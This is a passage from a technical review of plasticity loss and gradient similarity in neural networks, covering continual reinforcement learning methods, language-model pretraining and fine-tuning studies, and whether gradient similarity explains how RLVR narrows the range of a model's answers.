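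Rosseau and colleagues tracked the empirical NTK, and their methods kept it better conditioned, with more even eigenvalues. But their penalty also limits weight growth and can revive dead units, because it rotates a dead unit's weights as the active units move. They note that their norm-preserving networks don't necessarily preserve angles, so the gradients of different examples can still become correlated.

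A mixture-of-experts network contains several subnetworks, called experts, and sends each input to only a few of them. *SPHERE* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines plasticity in mixture-of-experts policies as the entropy-based effective rank of the empirical NTK. Controlling this rank directly takes a lot of computation, so the paper derives a substitute based on the experts' features and regularises that. Its penalty adapts the one in *Parseval Regularization for Continual Reinforcement Learning*, which keeps weight matrices orthogonal. Compared with the same network without the penalty, average success was 133% higher on a collection of robot-arm tasks and 50% higher on a collection of humanoid tasks, and the effective rank stayed higher.

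*SPHERE* also compares its method with C-CHAIN on five humanoid tasks (standing, walking, running, sliding and moving among poles). The average success rate was about 55% for the plain mixture of experts, 57% with C-CHAIN and 75% with SPHERE. The results varied widely between runs, but they suggest that C-CHAIN's advantage in ProcGen doesn't carry over to every continual reinforcement learning problem.

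**InterpLayers.** *Mitigating Plasticity Loss through Architectural Design in Continual Learning* changes the network instead of the training. Each layer mixes a fixed, parameter-free pathway with a learned one, using weights that depend on the input. The paper proves that this design bounds churn and that the mixing always contributes some rank to the kernel. The layers performed about as well as the best existing methods and also worked in combination with them. The rank guarantee is limited because, as shown earlier, a kernel can have full rank and still be extremely uneven.

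**Feature rank and weight size.** Prakash and colleagues add two penalties, one that keeps the effective rank of the features high and one that keeps the weights small. Together, they preserved plasticity in supervised and reinforcement learning. The penalties are meant to keep the loss's curvature from collapsing, not to reduce churn.

**Sample weight decay.** *The Rank and Gradient Lost in Non-Stationarity* (Wu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) focuses on the length of the gradient. If a program has minimised its loss on 999 stored episodes, their combined gradient is zero. A new episode then supplies the whole gradient but counts for only a thousandth of the average. As more episodes are stored, the gradient from new experience shrinks in proportion to $1/k$, where $k$ is the number of episodes. The argument is incomplete, because changing targets also produce a gradient, and that part vanishes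 only for the last step of an episode.

The proposed remedy is to sample recent experience more often. A stored step's weight falls linearly with age from 1 to a floor of 0.1. In a simulated humanoid running task, this raised the average return from 190 to 229. Favouring old experience instead lowered the score and shrank the gradients, which supports the suggested mechanism. But a schedule that favoured recent data more steeply scored only 133, so restoring the new data's share of the gradient does not fully explain the results.

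Wu and colleagues measured the size of the gradients and the share of units with very small gradients, but not how similar the gradients were between examples. They describe their method as complementary to kernel-based ones. The best score on the running task came from combining it with a method that shrinks the weights and adds noise. However, recent experience also resembles the data that comes next, so training on it could improve scores even if plasticity didn't change.

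### Cause or symptom?

None of these experiments changes gradient similarity alone.

| Method | What it measured about gradients | What else could explain the gain |
|---|---|---|
| C-CHAIN | Rank and dot products of batch loss gradients, in one game | Shorter gradients, steadier updates, more varied data |
| Dynamical isometry | Conditioning and effective rank of the NTK | Smaller weights, fewer dead units |
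| SPHERE | Effective rank of the NTK | Better-conditioned features |
| InterpLayers | Proved bounds on churn and loss of rank | A fixed pathway that stabilises the outputs |
| Sample weight decay | Gradient size and inactive units | More relevant training data |

The results still provide some evidence of causation. Several quite different methods that aim to keep the kernel even also kept networks learning, and the algebra shows why an uneven kernel should slow learning. Lyle and colleagues' offset experiment also supports causation, since it strengthened the coupling and damaged later learning. But it greatly enlarged the features too, so it doesn't isolate similarity either. Sample weight decay can improve performance without intervening on similarity, but similarity could still be one cause among several.

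A cleaner experiment would change the angles between gradients in the output layer while keeping the network's outputs the same. For example, the earlier features $(10,1,0)$ and $(10,0,1)$ have a cosine of 0.99. A fixed step could divide the first feature by 10, with the first output weight multiplied by 10 to compensate. The outputs and the gradients in earlier layers would stay the same, but the output layer would receive $(1,1,0)$ and $(1,0,1)$, whose cosine is 0.5. Because its gradients would be shorter, the output layer would need a learning rate about 50 times higher for a step on one example to change the output as much as before. If the altered copy then learned new tasks much faster than the original, the angle between the gradients would be the cause.

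## Do language models lose plasticity?

Small language models can lose plasticity, but the clearest evidence comes from pretraining runs that last far longer than any fine-tuning run. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next token in a large body of general text. There is much less research on whether fine-tuning or reinforcement learning reduces plasticity, and the results are mixed.

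### Eight languages in a loop

Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues trained eight Transformers with 5 million to 314 million parameters, excluding the embedding table. Each model trained on 5 billion tokens of English, then on the same amount of Chinese, French, Japanese, Spanish, German, Portuguese and Russian, and then started again with new English text, for up to 48 cycles.

At the end of each cycle, the researchers trained a copy of the model on 5 billion tokens of Vietnamese. They plotted its loss on unseen Vietnamese text against training steps and took the area under the curve. A smaller area means the copy started with a lower loss, learned faster or ended with a lower loss. They reset the optimiser at every change of language, so Adam's outdated running estimates can't explain slower learning.

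Every model eventually got worse at learning Vietnamese, but the effect was small. The two smallest models deteriorated from the second cycle onwards. Larger models improved at first, because learning the other languages helped with Vietnamese. The area fell by 0.5% for the 53M model and by more than 1.5% for the 314M model before it began to rise. The language trained on just before the test had an effect of about the same size. For the 12M model, the area was 2.82 after English and 2.87 after Japanese, a difference of 2%.

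To find when each model began to deteriorate, the researchers tested more often, but only after training on Chinese, German and Russian, which help with Vietnamese about equally. They smoothed the results and took the lowest point of each curve as the onset of plasticity loss. The table also gives the number of training tokens per parameter at that point.

| Parameters | Onset (language tasks) | Tokens at onset | Tokens per parameter |
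|---|---|---|---|
| 5M | 6 | 30 billion | 6,100 |
| 12M | 6 | 30 billion | 2,500 |
| 27M | 16 | 80 billion | 2,900 |
| 39M | 18 | 90 billion | 2,300 |
| 53M | 54 | 270 billion | 5,000 |
| 83M | 54 | 270 billion | 3,200 |
| 106M | 62 | 310 billion | 2,900 |
| 314M | 118 | 590 billion | 1,900 |

They fitted a power law to these onsets, where $T$ is the number of tasks and $P$ the number of parameters:

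$$T = 1.3\times10^{-5}\,P^{0.8269}$$

Under this law, doubling a model's size delays the onset by a factor of about 1.8. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues conclude that increasing model size delays plasticity loss, with diminishing returns, but can't prevent it.

The later onset in larger models is well supported, but the exponent is less certain. With eight data points and a standard error of 0.10, an exponent of 1 is still plausible, which would mean the onset grows in proportion to model size. The power law did predict held-out models better than a straight line, with a typical error of 18 tasks instead of 31. The result also depends on excluding the embedding table from the parameter count. With it included, the largest model has only about nine times as many parameters as the smallest, while its onset comes about 20 times later.

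The onset of plasticity loss is the point at which a model learns Vietnamese best, so a model just past it may still learn faster than it did early in training. The 27M model reached its onset after 80 billion tokens, but it took 320 billion to become worse at learning Vietnamese than it had been after the first cycle.

The 5M, 12M and 27M models eventually lost plasticity even when trained on a constant mixture of all eight languages, without abrupt changes of language. The 27M model took 475 billion tokens to fall below its first test result, compared with 320 billion when the languages alternated. However, the first test came after 5 billion tokens in the mixed run and after 40 billion in the alternating one, so the different baselines may explain some of the gap.

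### What changed inside the models

Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues tracked three suspected causes. None matched the decline in learning across all models:

- **Weight size** generally grew. But in the 106M model it fell between cycles 8 and 20, just as learning got worse, and in the 53M model it grew while learning was still improving.
- **Dormant units**, which are much less active than others in their layer, became common in the larger models. More than 95% of the units in one layer of the 53M model were dormant. In the 12M model, which lost the most plasticity of the three that the researchers examined closely, their share stopped rising after cycle 5.
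- **Attention heads**, the components that decide which earlier tokens to draw on, sometimes became "lazy", spreading their attention almost evenly, or "collapsed", fixing it on very few tokens. Collapsed heads became more common in the 53M model and less common in the 106M model.

The researchers write that they have not found a "smoking gun". Their study shows that language models can lose plasticity, but they did not measure gradient similarity, the rank of the empirical NTK or churn, so it doesn't test whether similar gradients are the reason. Lazy heads could link similar gradients to plasticity loss. A head that attends evenly to everything outputs roughly an average of the text so far, which may make its activations more alike across prompts and so raise gradient similarity.

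### Harder to fine-tune or easier to damage?

Long pretraining can also make a larger model worse after fine-tuning. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) took snapshots from different points in the pretraining of OLMo-1B, an open model with a billion parameters, and trained each to follow instructions. Before fine-tuning, the snapshot from 3 trillion tokens was better than the one from 2.3 trillion, but afterwards it was up to 3% worse on a test of instruction following and about 2% worse on science questions. The effect did not appear in 7B models pretrained on up to 3 trillion tokens.

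The power law fits these results fairly well. It predicts that plasticity loss begins at 1.8 trillion tokens for a model with 1 billion parameters, about 9 trillion for one with 7 billion, and about 10 trillion for one with 8 billion. Springer and colleagues note that Llama-3-8B was trained on 15 trillion tokens. Some released models may already be past the onset, but this extrapolates to a model 25 times larger than any that Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues trained.

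The two studies agree less closely than they appear to because they measure different things. Springer and colleagues attribute the decline to "progressive sensitivity", meaning that a parameter change of the same size does more damage after longer pretraining. They show this in models of 15 to 90 million parameters by adding random noise to the weights and by fine-tuning.

They also analyse a two-layer linear network that learns the features of its task one at a time, strongest first. Learning a feature of strength $\sigma$ lowers the loss by $\sigma^2$. But if noise of variance $\gamma^2$ is then added to every weight, the feature adds $2d\gamma^2\sigma$ to the loss, where $d$ is the width of the network, so learning it lowers the loss overall only if $\sigma > 2d\gamma^2$. With $d=100$ and $\gamma^2=0.001$, the threshold is 0.2. Learning a feature of strength 0.5 lowers the loss by 0.25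 and the noise raises it by 0.1, whereas for a feature of strength 0.1 the loss falls by 0.01 and rises by 0.02.

The harm from very long pretraining is closer to catastrophic forgetting than to loss of plasticity. When Springer and colleagues tuned the learning rate separately for each snapshot of a 30M model, very long pretraining eventually worsened results on the new task for only two of six datasets, while prediction of general text got worse for four. Progressive sensitivity also suggests longer gradients rather than more aligned ones, since a small random change to the parameters alters an output in proportion to the length of that output's gradient.

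Plasticity depends on pretraining settings as well as pretraining length. In *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026) pretrained models of up to 4 billion parameters with different amounts of weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step. Values above the usual 0.1 led to better results after fine-tuning, sometimes despite worse pretraining results. In a 1B model trained for an unusually long time, raising weight decay from 0.1 to 0.3 increased the pretraining loss from 2.609 to 2.621, but the model did noticeably better after fine-tuning on reasoning tasks.

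Han and colleagues measure plasticity by performance after fine-tuning, so a model that starts out better can also score higher. They suggest that weight decay makes useful information easier to read from the model's activations, so the model has less to learn during fine-tuning. Weight decay also roughly halved the rank of the matrices that determine where attention goes. This result is about weight matrices rather than the NTK, but it shows that low rank inside a model doesn't always mean worse learning later.

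### Shorter sequences of text tasks

In *Forget Forgetting*, Cho, Moon and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3.2-1B on eight text tasks in turn, including meeting summarisation, coding and mathematics, while replaying stored examples from earlier tasks. They report only the scores after the last task, which don't separate how well the model learned each task from how much it later forgot. They measured learning of new tasks separately only in image classifiers, where accuracy on new classes fell as they stored more old examples.

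Cho and colleagues argue that the average gradients of the new and stored data become highly aligned, which makes training steps shorter. They don't measure the alignment, and alignment would make the steps longer. Suppose that new data make up 20% of the training mixture and have an average gradient of length 1, while the stored data, which the model already fits, have one of length 0.1. The combined gradient has length 0.28 if the two point the same way and 0.22 if they are perpendicular. The step is short because the new data count for only a fifth of the average.

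In *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?*, Liu and Mou (2026) found a much larger loss in a much smaller model. They kept only the first block of T5-small, a pretrained Transformer, and trained it to decode artificial text with a cipher that changed for each task. After 50 tasks, its score on unseen text, a measure of overlap with the correct output, had fallen to 20%. When they instead replaced the old task's examples with the new task's a few at a time, the model kept most of its ability to learn.

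One study concludes that tests with abrupt changes may exaggerate plasticity loss. The other study's mixed-language result shows that a gradual or constant stream of data doesn't always prevent this loss, but the two studies differ greatly in model size, training length and realism.

### Plasticity after fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

A direct test found that reinforcement learning could improve later learning. In *Prior Action Control Causally Alters Language-Model Plasticity*, Schulz (2026) trained pairs of copies of Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model, on a text game in which each play consists of two answers, each A or B. In each pair, one copy was usually rewarded only for answering B and then A, while the other received the same rewards in the same order whatever it answered. Reference copies had no reward training, and all copies also practised a second game.

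After 64 updates, each copy learned a new version of the game with different answer tokens. The copies whose rewards had depended on their answers improved by 3.8 points more than the reference copies, measured in expected reward on a scale of 100. Their twins improved by 0.6 points more, indistinguishable from zero. Most of the first group's advantage came from the answers they had practised, since other copies trained on the same answers without the rewards gained 3.35 points. But the rewards also mattered. In a second experiment, both copies trained on identical answers with the same number of rewards, and the one whose rewards followed a rule learned a new three-step task faster.

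Schulz also predicted these differences before the new training began. He approximated each copy using its starting answers and its Jacobian, the table of its output gradients. The dot products of these gradients make up the empirical NTK. The predicted advantages on the four versions of the new task ranged from 3.1 to 5.4 points, and the observed ones from 3.3 to 5.4. When he replaced both copies' Jacobians with that of the model they had been trained from, the predicted advantage almost disappeared.

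This is good evidence that a language model's gradients affect how fast it learns next, and that a short period of reward training can improve them. Schulz doesn't report whether the gradients became more or less similar. The experiment is also very different from ordinary RLVR, because he trained only part of the last four layers and the tasks were simple games.

Supervised fine-tuning can have the opposite effect. *When RL Fails after SFT* (2026) reports that models with too much supervised fine-tuning improve little in later reinforcement learning. These models were overconfident in their token choices, and small parameter changes could raise the loss sharply. Merging them with the original model and resetting selected units improved results on mathematics and agentic tasks.

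Overconfidence could hinder learning in two ways. Prakash and colleagues' analysis implies that it can collapse the weighted kernel without making output gradients more similar. It also reduces exploration, since a model that gives nearly the same wrong answer every time gets no signal from GRPO. Such a model might still learn well from a correct example, so poor progress in reinforcement learning doesn't by itself show a loss of plasticity.

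A small experiment suggests that plasticity loss can be confined to some of a model's weights. *The Kinetics of Training* (2026) tests whether an aged copy of Pythia-70M, a 70-million-parameter language model, can still form a new circuit, a group of components that work together on one function. Resetting the weights that control where attention goes restored this ability in all six runs, while resetting the weights that control what information attention passes on restored it in none, the same result as with no reset.

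*On the Plasticity and Stability for Post-Training Large Language Models* (2026) uses "plasticity" in a different sense, for the part of the GRPO gradient that raises the reward. This part often conflicts with the part that keeps the model close to a reference model. The conflict can slow training, but it doesn't measure a loss of the ability to learn.

### Trillions of tokens and a few hundred steps

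The pretraining results are a poor guide to RLVR because the time scales differ so much. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues' smallest model reached the onset of plasticity loss after about 57,000 training steps and their largest after 1.1 million, whereas an RLVR run may last only a few hundred. A run of 500 steps, each using 128 prompts with 8 responses of 1,000 tokens, would cover about half a billion tokens. That is 1/18,000 of the tokens needed to reach the onset that the power law gives for a 7B model.

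But the number of tokens may be the wrong measure, because a fine-tuned model has already been through pretraining and fine-tuning data are much narrower than general text. In Lyle and colleagues' offset experiment, a small network developed strongly coupled gradients after a few hundred steps on an unsuitable target. Short training can therefore reduce plasticity in some networks, so a short run doesn't rule out plasticity loss in language models. None of these studies tests a full-size model's ability to learn something unrelated at several points in an RLVR run, as Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues did with Vietnamese during pretraining.

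## How similar are the gradients of different prompts in a language model?

Nguyen and colleagues' account holds only if the gradients of different prompts become more alike as a language model trains. The few direct measurements show moderate similarity between the gradients of rewordings of one task, and negative similarity between those of some pairs of coding problems. No published study appears to follow the gradients of unrelated prompts through the fine-tuning of a large model, partly because these gradients are very hard to measure.

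### Gradients with billions of entries

In a model with 7 billion parameters, the gradient of one response has 7 billion entries. At two bytes per entry, the gradients of 1,000 responses take up 14 terabytes, so researchers use approximations.

The simplest way to shrink gradients before comparing them is to keep only the part for some of the parameters. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) compares 800 training examples using the gradient of a single matrix in the last attention layer, which still has more than 26 million entries. The result depends on the layer, however. *Prompt-Robust Language Models* (Sadrieh and Štefánik, 2026) found that in Llama-3.1-8B, the gradients of reworded prompts had an average cosine of 0.35 in the first attention layer and 0.60 in the last. Comparing only the last layers can therefore overstate how similar the whole gradients are. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* also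 subtracts column averages from its table of cosines, which removes any similarity that all the examples share and would make a general rise in similarity across prompts hard to detect.

LoRA, a common fine-tuning method, freezes the model's weights and trains small matrices added to them. The gradients of these matrices are small enough to store, and they cover everything that LoRA trains. But half of the matrices start at zero, so the other half have zero gradient at the first step. Sadrieh and Štefánik left the first-step measurement out of their averages because it was an outlier.

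In the output layer, as shown earlier, gradient similarity is the similarity of two examples' features multiplied by the similarity of their error signals. *Gradients Know What Outcomes Don't* (2026) proves that a cosine score that takes little compute closely approximates this product for whole responses. Two correct responses can score near zero if they rely on different hidden features. *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models* (Tomihari, 2026) measured only the features and found average cosines between samples of 0.61 in Pythia-2.8B and 0.66 in Qwen2.5-3B. The gradients are probably less similar than the features, because the largest entry of an error signal usually belongs to the target token, and different contexts usually have different target tokens.

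**Random projections** compress every gradient by multiplying it by the same random matrix, which roughly preserves dot products. With 10,000 random directions, the estimated cosine of two nearly perpendicular gradients is typically off by about 0.01. This method covers all the parameters, but it can't distinguish a cosine of 0.001 from zero and still requires computing every full gradient once.

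**Changes in log-probability** can be used to estimate similarity without comparing gradients. The method is to take a training step on one response and record how much the log-probabilities of other responses change. *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* (Ren and Sutherland, 2024) divides the squared change by the squared sizes of the other factors in the side-effect formula. This gives a lower bound on the squared learning rate times the squared size of the kernel entries. The bound can be far below the true value and has no sign, so the paper tracks the direction of the change separately.

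Other shortcuts discard part of the response or part of the gradient. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) uses only the first token of each response, which gives little information about a long solution to a mathematics problem. *BPPO* (2026) keeps only the largest 10 to 100,000 entries of each gradient.

### Length, shared words and Adam

*Grad Detect* (2026) uses cosines because the norm of a gradient varies with the length of the text, but cosines can also depend on length. Suppose that, in a set of answers, each token's gradient has norm 1 and any two tokens' gradients have a cosine of 0.01. An answer's gradient is the sum of its tokens' gradients, so two answers of 10 tokens have a cosine of 0.09, and two answers of 1,000 tokens have a cosine of 0.91. If a model's responses grow longer during training, their gradients can therefore become more alike even if the cosines between token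 gradients stay the same.

When a model samples responses from its own distribution, the expected gradient of their log-probability is zero, because the probabilities of all possible responses to a prompt add up to 1. The expected dot product between the gradients of sampled responses to two different prompts is therefore zero, however similar the prompts are. Training has a systematic effect only because the advantages weight the responses unequally, so a useful measure of gradient similarity has to include those weights.

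Shared wording also raises similarity. In *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024) prove for simplified models that the dot product between two responses' gradients grows as they share more tokens. So two solutions with unrelated mathematics can have partly similar gradients if they end with the same stock phrase. *GradientSpace* (2025), however, compares 500 pairs of texts in Llama-2-7B and finds that similarity in meaning, measured by comparing the texts' embeddings, poorly predicts the cosine between their LoRA gradients.

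The effect of a training step also depends on the optimiser, and a measured cosine can have the wrong sign for predicting what an Adam step does. Suppose two gradients both have 10 in one entry, while in 50 other entries one has 1 and the other has −1. Their dot product is 100 − 50 = 50, so a plain gradient descent step on either would move both outputs in the same direction. Adam's first step instead moves every parameter by about the same distance, using only the sign of each gradient entry. If that step raises the first output, it changes the second in proportion to 10 − 50 = −40, so the second falls.

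### When one problem's progress hurts another

Barakat, Pahwa and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Interference in LLM Post-Training*, avoid comparing individual responses. Let $p(x)$ be the probability that the model answers prompt $x$ correctly. They define the similarity of two prompts as the dot product of the gradients of their success probabilities:

$$\kappa(x,x')=\nabla_\theta p(x)\cdot\nabla_\theta p(x')$$

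The interference between two prompts has the same sign as $\kappa$. The gradient of $p(x)$ equals $p(x)$ times the average gradient of the log-probability of correct responses, so $\kappa$ tends to be close to zero for problems that the model rarely solves.

Barakat and colleagues use the kernel to explain why training a model directly for pass@k can lower pass@1. For a single prompt the two goals can't conflict, because the pass@k gradient is the pass@1 gradient multiplied by the weight $k(1-p)^{k-1}$, where $p$ is the model's probability of solving the problem. But this weight differs between prompts. For $k=8$ it is 3.8 at $p=0.1$ and 0.0000008 at $p=0.9$, so pass@8 training almost ignores problems that the model usually solves.

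Let $a(x)$ be the dot product of prompt $x$'s gradient with the average pass@1 gradient over all prompts. It measures whether progress on $x$ helps the model's average. The dot product between the overall pass@k and pass@1 gradients is then

$$\nabla J_k\cdot\nabla J_1=\mathbb{E}_x\big[k(1-p(x))^{k-1}\,a(x)\big]$$

where $J_k$ is the average pass@k. With equal weights, the average of $a(x)$ can't be negative. It can be negative under the pass@k weights if progress on the hard prompts hurts the rest, and a small pass@k step then lowers pass@1. If no two prompts interfere negatively, this can't happen for any $k$.

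A toy example has one easy problem, which the model solves 86% of the time, and one hard problem, which it solves 10% of the time. The model represents them almost identically, but they need opposite answers, like the two photographs described earlier, so their gradients have a cosine of −0.98. One large step on pass@10 raises it from 0.83 to 0.95 but lowers pass@1 from 0.48 to 0.46.

Barakat and colleagues then looked for the effect in an 8B and a 7B reasoning model, using 2,000 competition mathematics problems and gradients for the final hidden layer only. For the Llama-based model, they selected 464 easy problems, with success rates above 85%, and 86 hard ones, with rates below 10%. The average of $a(x)$ was 0.0028 with equal weights and −0.0011 with the pass@k weights. Its values were mostly negative for the hard problems and positive for the easy ones. However, leaving out problems of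 medium difficulty makes a conflict easier to find, and they describe the experiment as a controlled stress test.

They also trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct for pass@8 in five runs of 500 steps and tested it on 500 held-out problems. Here they used the gradients of all 2.6 million LoRA parameters.

| Training step | Pass@1 | Pass@8 | Cosine between the pass@1 and pass@8 gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
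| 0 | 70.1% | 83.8% | 0.03 |
| 125 | 69.8% | 84.5% | −0.07 |
| 250 | 69.2% | 85.0% | −0.15 |
| 375 | 68.5% | 85.0% | −0.13 |
| 500 | 67.7% | 85.5% | −0.25 |

The falling cosine fits the theory, but it compares two averages over all the prompts, so it doesn't show how the similarity between individual prompts' gradients changed. The dot product is also symmetric, so wherever it is negative, a small step along the pass@1 gradient raises pass@1 and lowers pass@8, the same pattern as in diversity collapse. The harm then comes from opposed gradients, not from gradients that have become alike.

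The most direct measurements of different prompts are for code. In Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct, 5.6% of pairs among 164 problems from the HumanEval benchmark interfered negatively. In Llama-3.1-8B, 23.3% of pairs among 60 problems from another benchmark, MBPP, did. The models and the problems both differ, so the gap can't be attributed to either. The five most negative HumanEval pairs had cosines between −0.11 and −0.26, but the model solved every problem in them at least 69% of the time, so negative interference is not confined to hard problems.

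All these estimates are noisy. In the Llama mathematics test, judging by the weights, 38 of the 86 hard problems had only one correct response in 32, so the whole gradient estimate for each came from a single response. Estimates for very easy problems are noisy for another reason. If the model always solves a problem, its success probability can't rise, so the true gradient is zero. An estimate from responses that are all correct mostly reflects which responses the model happened to produce. The HumanEval pair with the most negative similarity consists of two such problems.

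The researchers also sampled the responses at a temperature of 0.7, which makes likely tokens even more likely than they are under the model's own probabilities. The gradients of such responses may share a direction that increases the model's confidence, which could make prompts look more alike than they are.

### Rewordings of the same task

Sadrieh and Štefánik measured a much easier kind of similarity, between prompts that phrase the same task in different ways. They fine-tuned models on 48 datasets, each with several such prompt templates. For example, one template might ask for the more plausible cause of an event, and another might ask the model to complete a sentence after "because". For two Llama models, they computed a separate gradient for each template every 1,000 steps.

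| | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.1-8B (LoRA) |
|---|---|---|
| Average cosine between templates | 0.54 | 0.55 |
| Lowest cosine between two templates | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| Parameters on which templates have opposite signs | 57% | 64% |
| Length lost by averaging the gradients | 20% | 18% |

These prompts ask for the same thing and usually have the same answer, so the gradients of unrelated mathematics problems could be much less similar.

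The share of parameters with opposite gradient signs makes the templates' gradients seem to conflict more than they do. Sadrieh and Štefánik count a parameter if its gradient has opposite signs for at least two templates, and many of their datasets have about five templates. Five unrelated gradients would have opposite signs on 94% of parameters. Five gradients with normally distributed entries and a cosine of 0.5 between every pair would have them on two thirds. The reported percentages are therefore roughly what the average cosine implies. The loss of length from averaging is too, because the average of five equally long gradients with pairwise cosines of 0.54 is about 20% shorter than each gradient.

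Sadrieh and Štefánik argue that, because of this interference, putting all the templates in one batch works worse than using one template per batch. But the two methods' average test scores differed by at most 0.01 on a 0-to-1 scale, and both 8B models did slightly better with mixed batches. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (Sadrieh, 2026) gives stronger evidence that the conflicts matter. Its methods for resolving sign conflicts between gradients nearly halved the variance between rewordings of the same example in fully fine-tuned models, with little loss of accuracy.

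### Different responses to the same prompt

Earlier researchers mostly studied how training on one response changes the probability of others. Ren and Sutherland fine-tuned models of up to 2.8 billion parameters on 5,000 prompts with preferred answers. During training, they tracked the probabilities of other responses to 500 of the prompts, including paraphrases, rejected answers and scrambled words.

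Although the models never trained on paraphrases or rejected answers, both became slightly more likely at first and less likely later. Ren and Sutherland explain this by two opposing effects. Training on one answer raises the probability of similar answers through the kernel, but it also lowers the probability of everything else because the probabilities must add up to 1. The upward effect weakens as the model learns the answer. Scrambled words, which have little similarity to the answer, became less likely throughout.

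The preferred answer to a different training question also kept becoming more likely. Ren and Sutherland suggest that this coupling between unrelated prompts may explain why a fine-tuned model sometimes answers one question with material from another.

They also studied direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of answers to raise the probability of the preferred one relative to the rejected one. Under DPO, almost every response they tracked became less likely, including the preferred ones. They call the cause the squeezing effect. Suppose a model gives three tokens probabilities of 90%, 9% and 1%, and training penalises the third. A step of size 1 applied directly to the raw scores behind them changes the probabilities to 95.6%, 4.3% and 0.2%. The second token loses more than half its probability although training did not penalise it, and the most likely token gains.

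In their DPO runs, the total log-probability of the model's most likely tokens rose from −113 to −63 over eight passes through the data. Squeezing is strongest when the penalised response was already unlikely, so it should be weaker in on-policy training, where such responses are rare. Squeezing also complicates the log-probability method of measuring similarity, because a response can become less likely even if its features are not similar to those of the penalised one. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) extends the framework to GRPO with a score meant to identify harmful tokens before each update.

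Yuan and colleagues gave a related explanation of why preferred and rejected answers often rise or fall together, which they call gradient entanglement. If $g_w$ and $g_l$ are the log-probability gradients of the preferred and rejected answers, a DPO step changes the two log-probabilities by approximately

$$\Delta\log\pi_w\approx C\,(\|g_w\|^2-g_w\cdot g_l),\qquad \Delta\log\pi_l\approx C\,(g_w\cdot g_l-\|g_l\|^2)$$

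where $C$ is a positive number. Suppose the gradients have lengths 1 and 2 and a cosine of 0.8, so that their dot product is 1.6. The preferred answer's log-probability changes by −0.6$C$ and the rejected one's by −2.4$C$. The gap between them widens, as DPO intends, but the good answer becomes less likely. In practice, the rejected answer often has the longer gradient, and then both probabilities can fall. Razin et al. (2025), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, reduced this problem by filtering out the training pairs that contributed most to it.

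*BPPO* finds that in GRPO, two responses to the same prompt have much more similar gradients if both are correct or both are wrong than if one is correct and the other wrong. It reports these similarities divided by the average similarity between responses to different prompts, so we can't tell whether that average is large or small, which would be relevant to Nguyen and colleagues' account.

### Does similarity grow during fine-tuning?

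The similarity between gradients of prompts that reword the same task hardly changed during training. Their average cosine similarity in Llama-3.2-1B was 0.53 at the start and 0.55 after 6,000 steps. In the 8B model, it stayed between 0.51 and 0.57 after the first measurement.

Ren and Sutherland also measured changes in log-probability and found that the relative influence of one type of response on another stayed fairly stable during both supervised fine-tuning and DPO. However, they compared different responses to the same prompts, and relative influence can stay stable even if all the kernel's entries grow together. In their earlier test on handwritten digits, the size of the kernel changed a lot, while the ranking of which digits influenced each other stayed fairly stable. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) assumes this kind of stability and cites earlier evidence from short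 runs of supervised fine-tuning.

The closest measurement across unrelated examples comes from a much smaller model. *Understanding the Evolution of the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2025) tracks the neural tangent kernel of BERT-small as the model learns to classify 1,024 film reviews. The kernel came to match the labels more closely, which means that gradients increasingly reflected whether two reviews had the same label. This can happen without an increase in average similarity.

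These results do not directly test the central premise of Nguyen and colleagues' account. A direct test would fix a set of unrelated prompts and responses before RLVR begins and compute the cosines between their log-probability gradients at several points in training. Keeping the responses fixed would prevent changes in their length or wording from affecting the result.

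## Does growing gradient similarity explain why reinforcement learning narrows a language model's answers?

The published evidence doesn't yet support this explanation. Nguyen and colleagues showed that GRPO training on some mathematics problems changes a model's answers to other problems, and that these changes grow during training and make old correct solutions less likely. But they inferred gradient similarity from the size of the changes, which can also grow because the gradients get larger. It is also puzzling that old correct solutions become less likely, because training on one correct solution should make others with similar gradients more likely.

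### Better on the first attempt, worse after hundreds

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) made the narrowing widely known with *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They compared RLVR-trained models with their base models on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models did better on the first attempt, but with tens or hundreds of attempts per problem, the base models caught up and then solved more problems. On Minerva, a set of quantitative reasoning problems, a 32B base model led its trained version by about 9% with 128 attempts per problem. In their own training run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 kept falling. Raising the trained model's sampling temperature until its outputs were as varied as the base model's recovered only a little of the loss.

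Yue and colleagues concluded that RLVR makes a model better at finding solutions it could already produce, without teaching it new ones. The ProRL team, which trained a 1.5B model for longer and on more varied tasks, replied that longer training expands what a model can solve. *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) tries to reconcile the two sides with a two-stage account of how training moves probability between responses.

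Part of the dispute is about measurement. A trained model's pass@k curve can cross the base model's by chance, and a limit on response length can create or hide a crossing, because base models often run out of tokens before they answer. *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why* (Yang, 2026) retested nine public RLVR models at the usual length limits. Only one showed a statistically supported crossing, which was no longer supported after correction for multiple tests. Yue and colleagues had analysed four of the nine models.

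Reinforcement learning does narrow some models' answers, but often only slightly. On 1,060 new competition problems with a 32,000-token limit, Yang found supported crossings for two 1.5B models, one of them ProRL's. ProRL's model gained 11.4 percentage points at pass@1 but lost 2.1 at pass@128, so prolonged training did not prevent a loss. Two 7B models showed no supported loss. Yang also trained the small mathematics model Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with four versions of GRPO. All four fell behind the base model at around 200 attempts, but at 4,096 attempts they trailed by only 10 to 17 problems out of 3,000.

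### What Nguyen and colleagues measured

Nguyen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, its 7B version and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO for 500 steps. They used about 40,000 mathematics problems and sampled eight responses per prompt.

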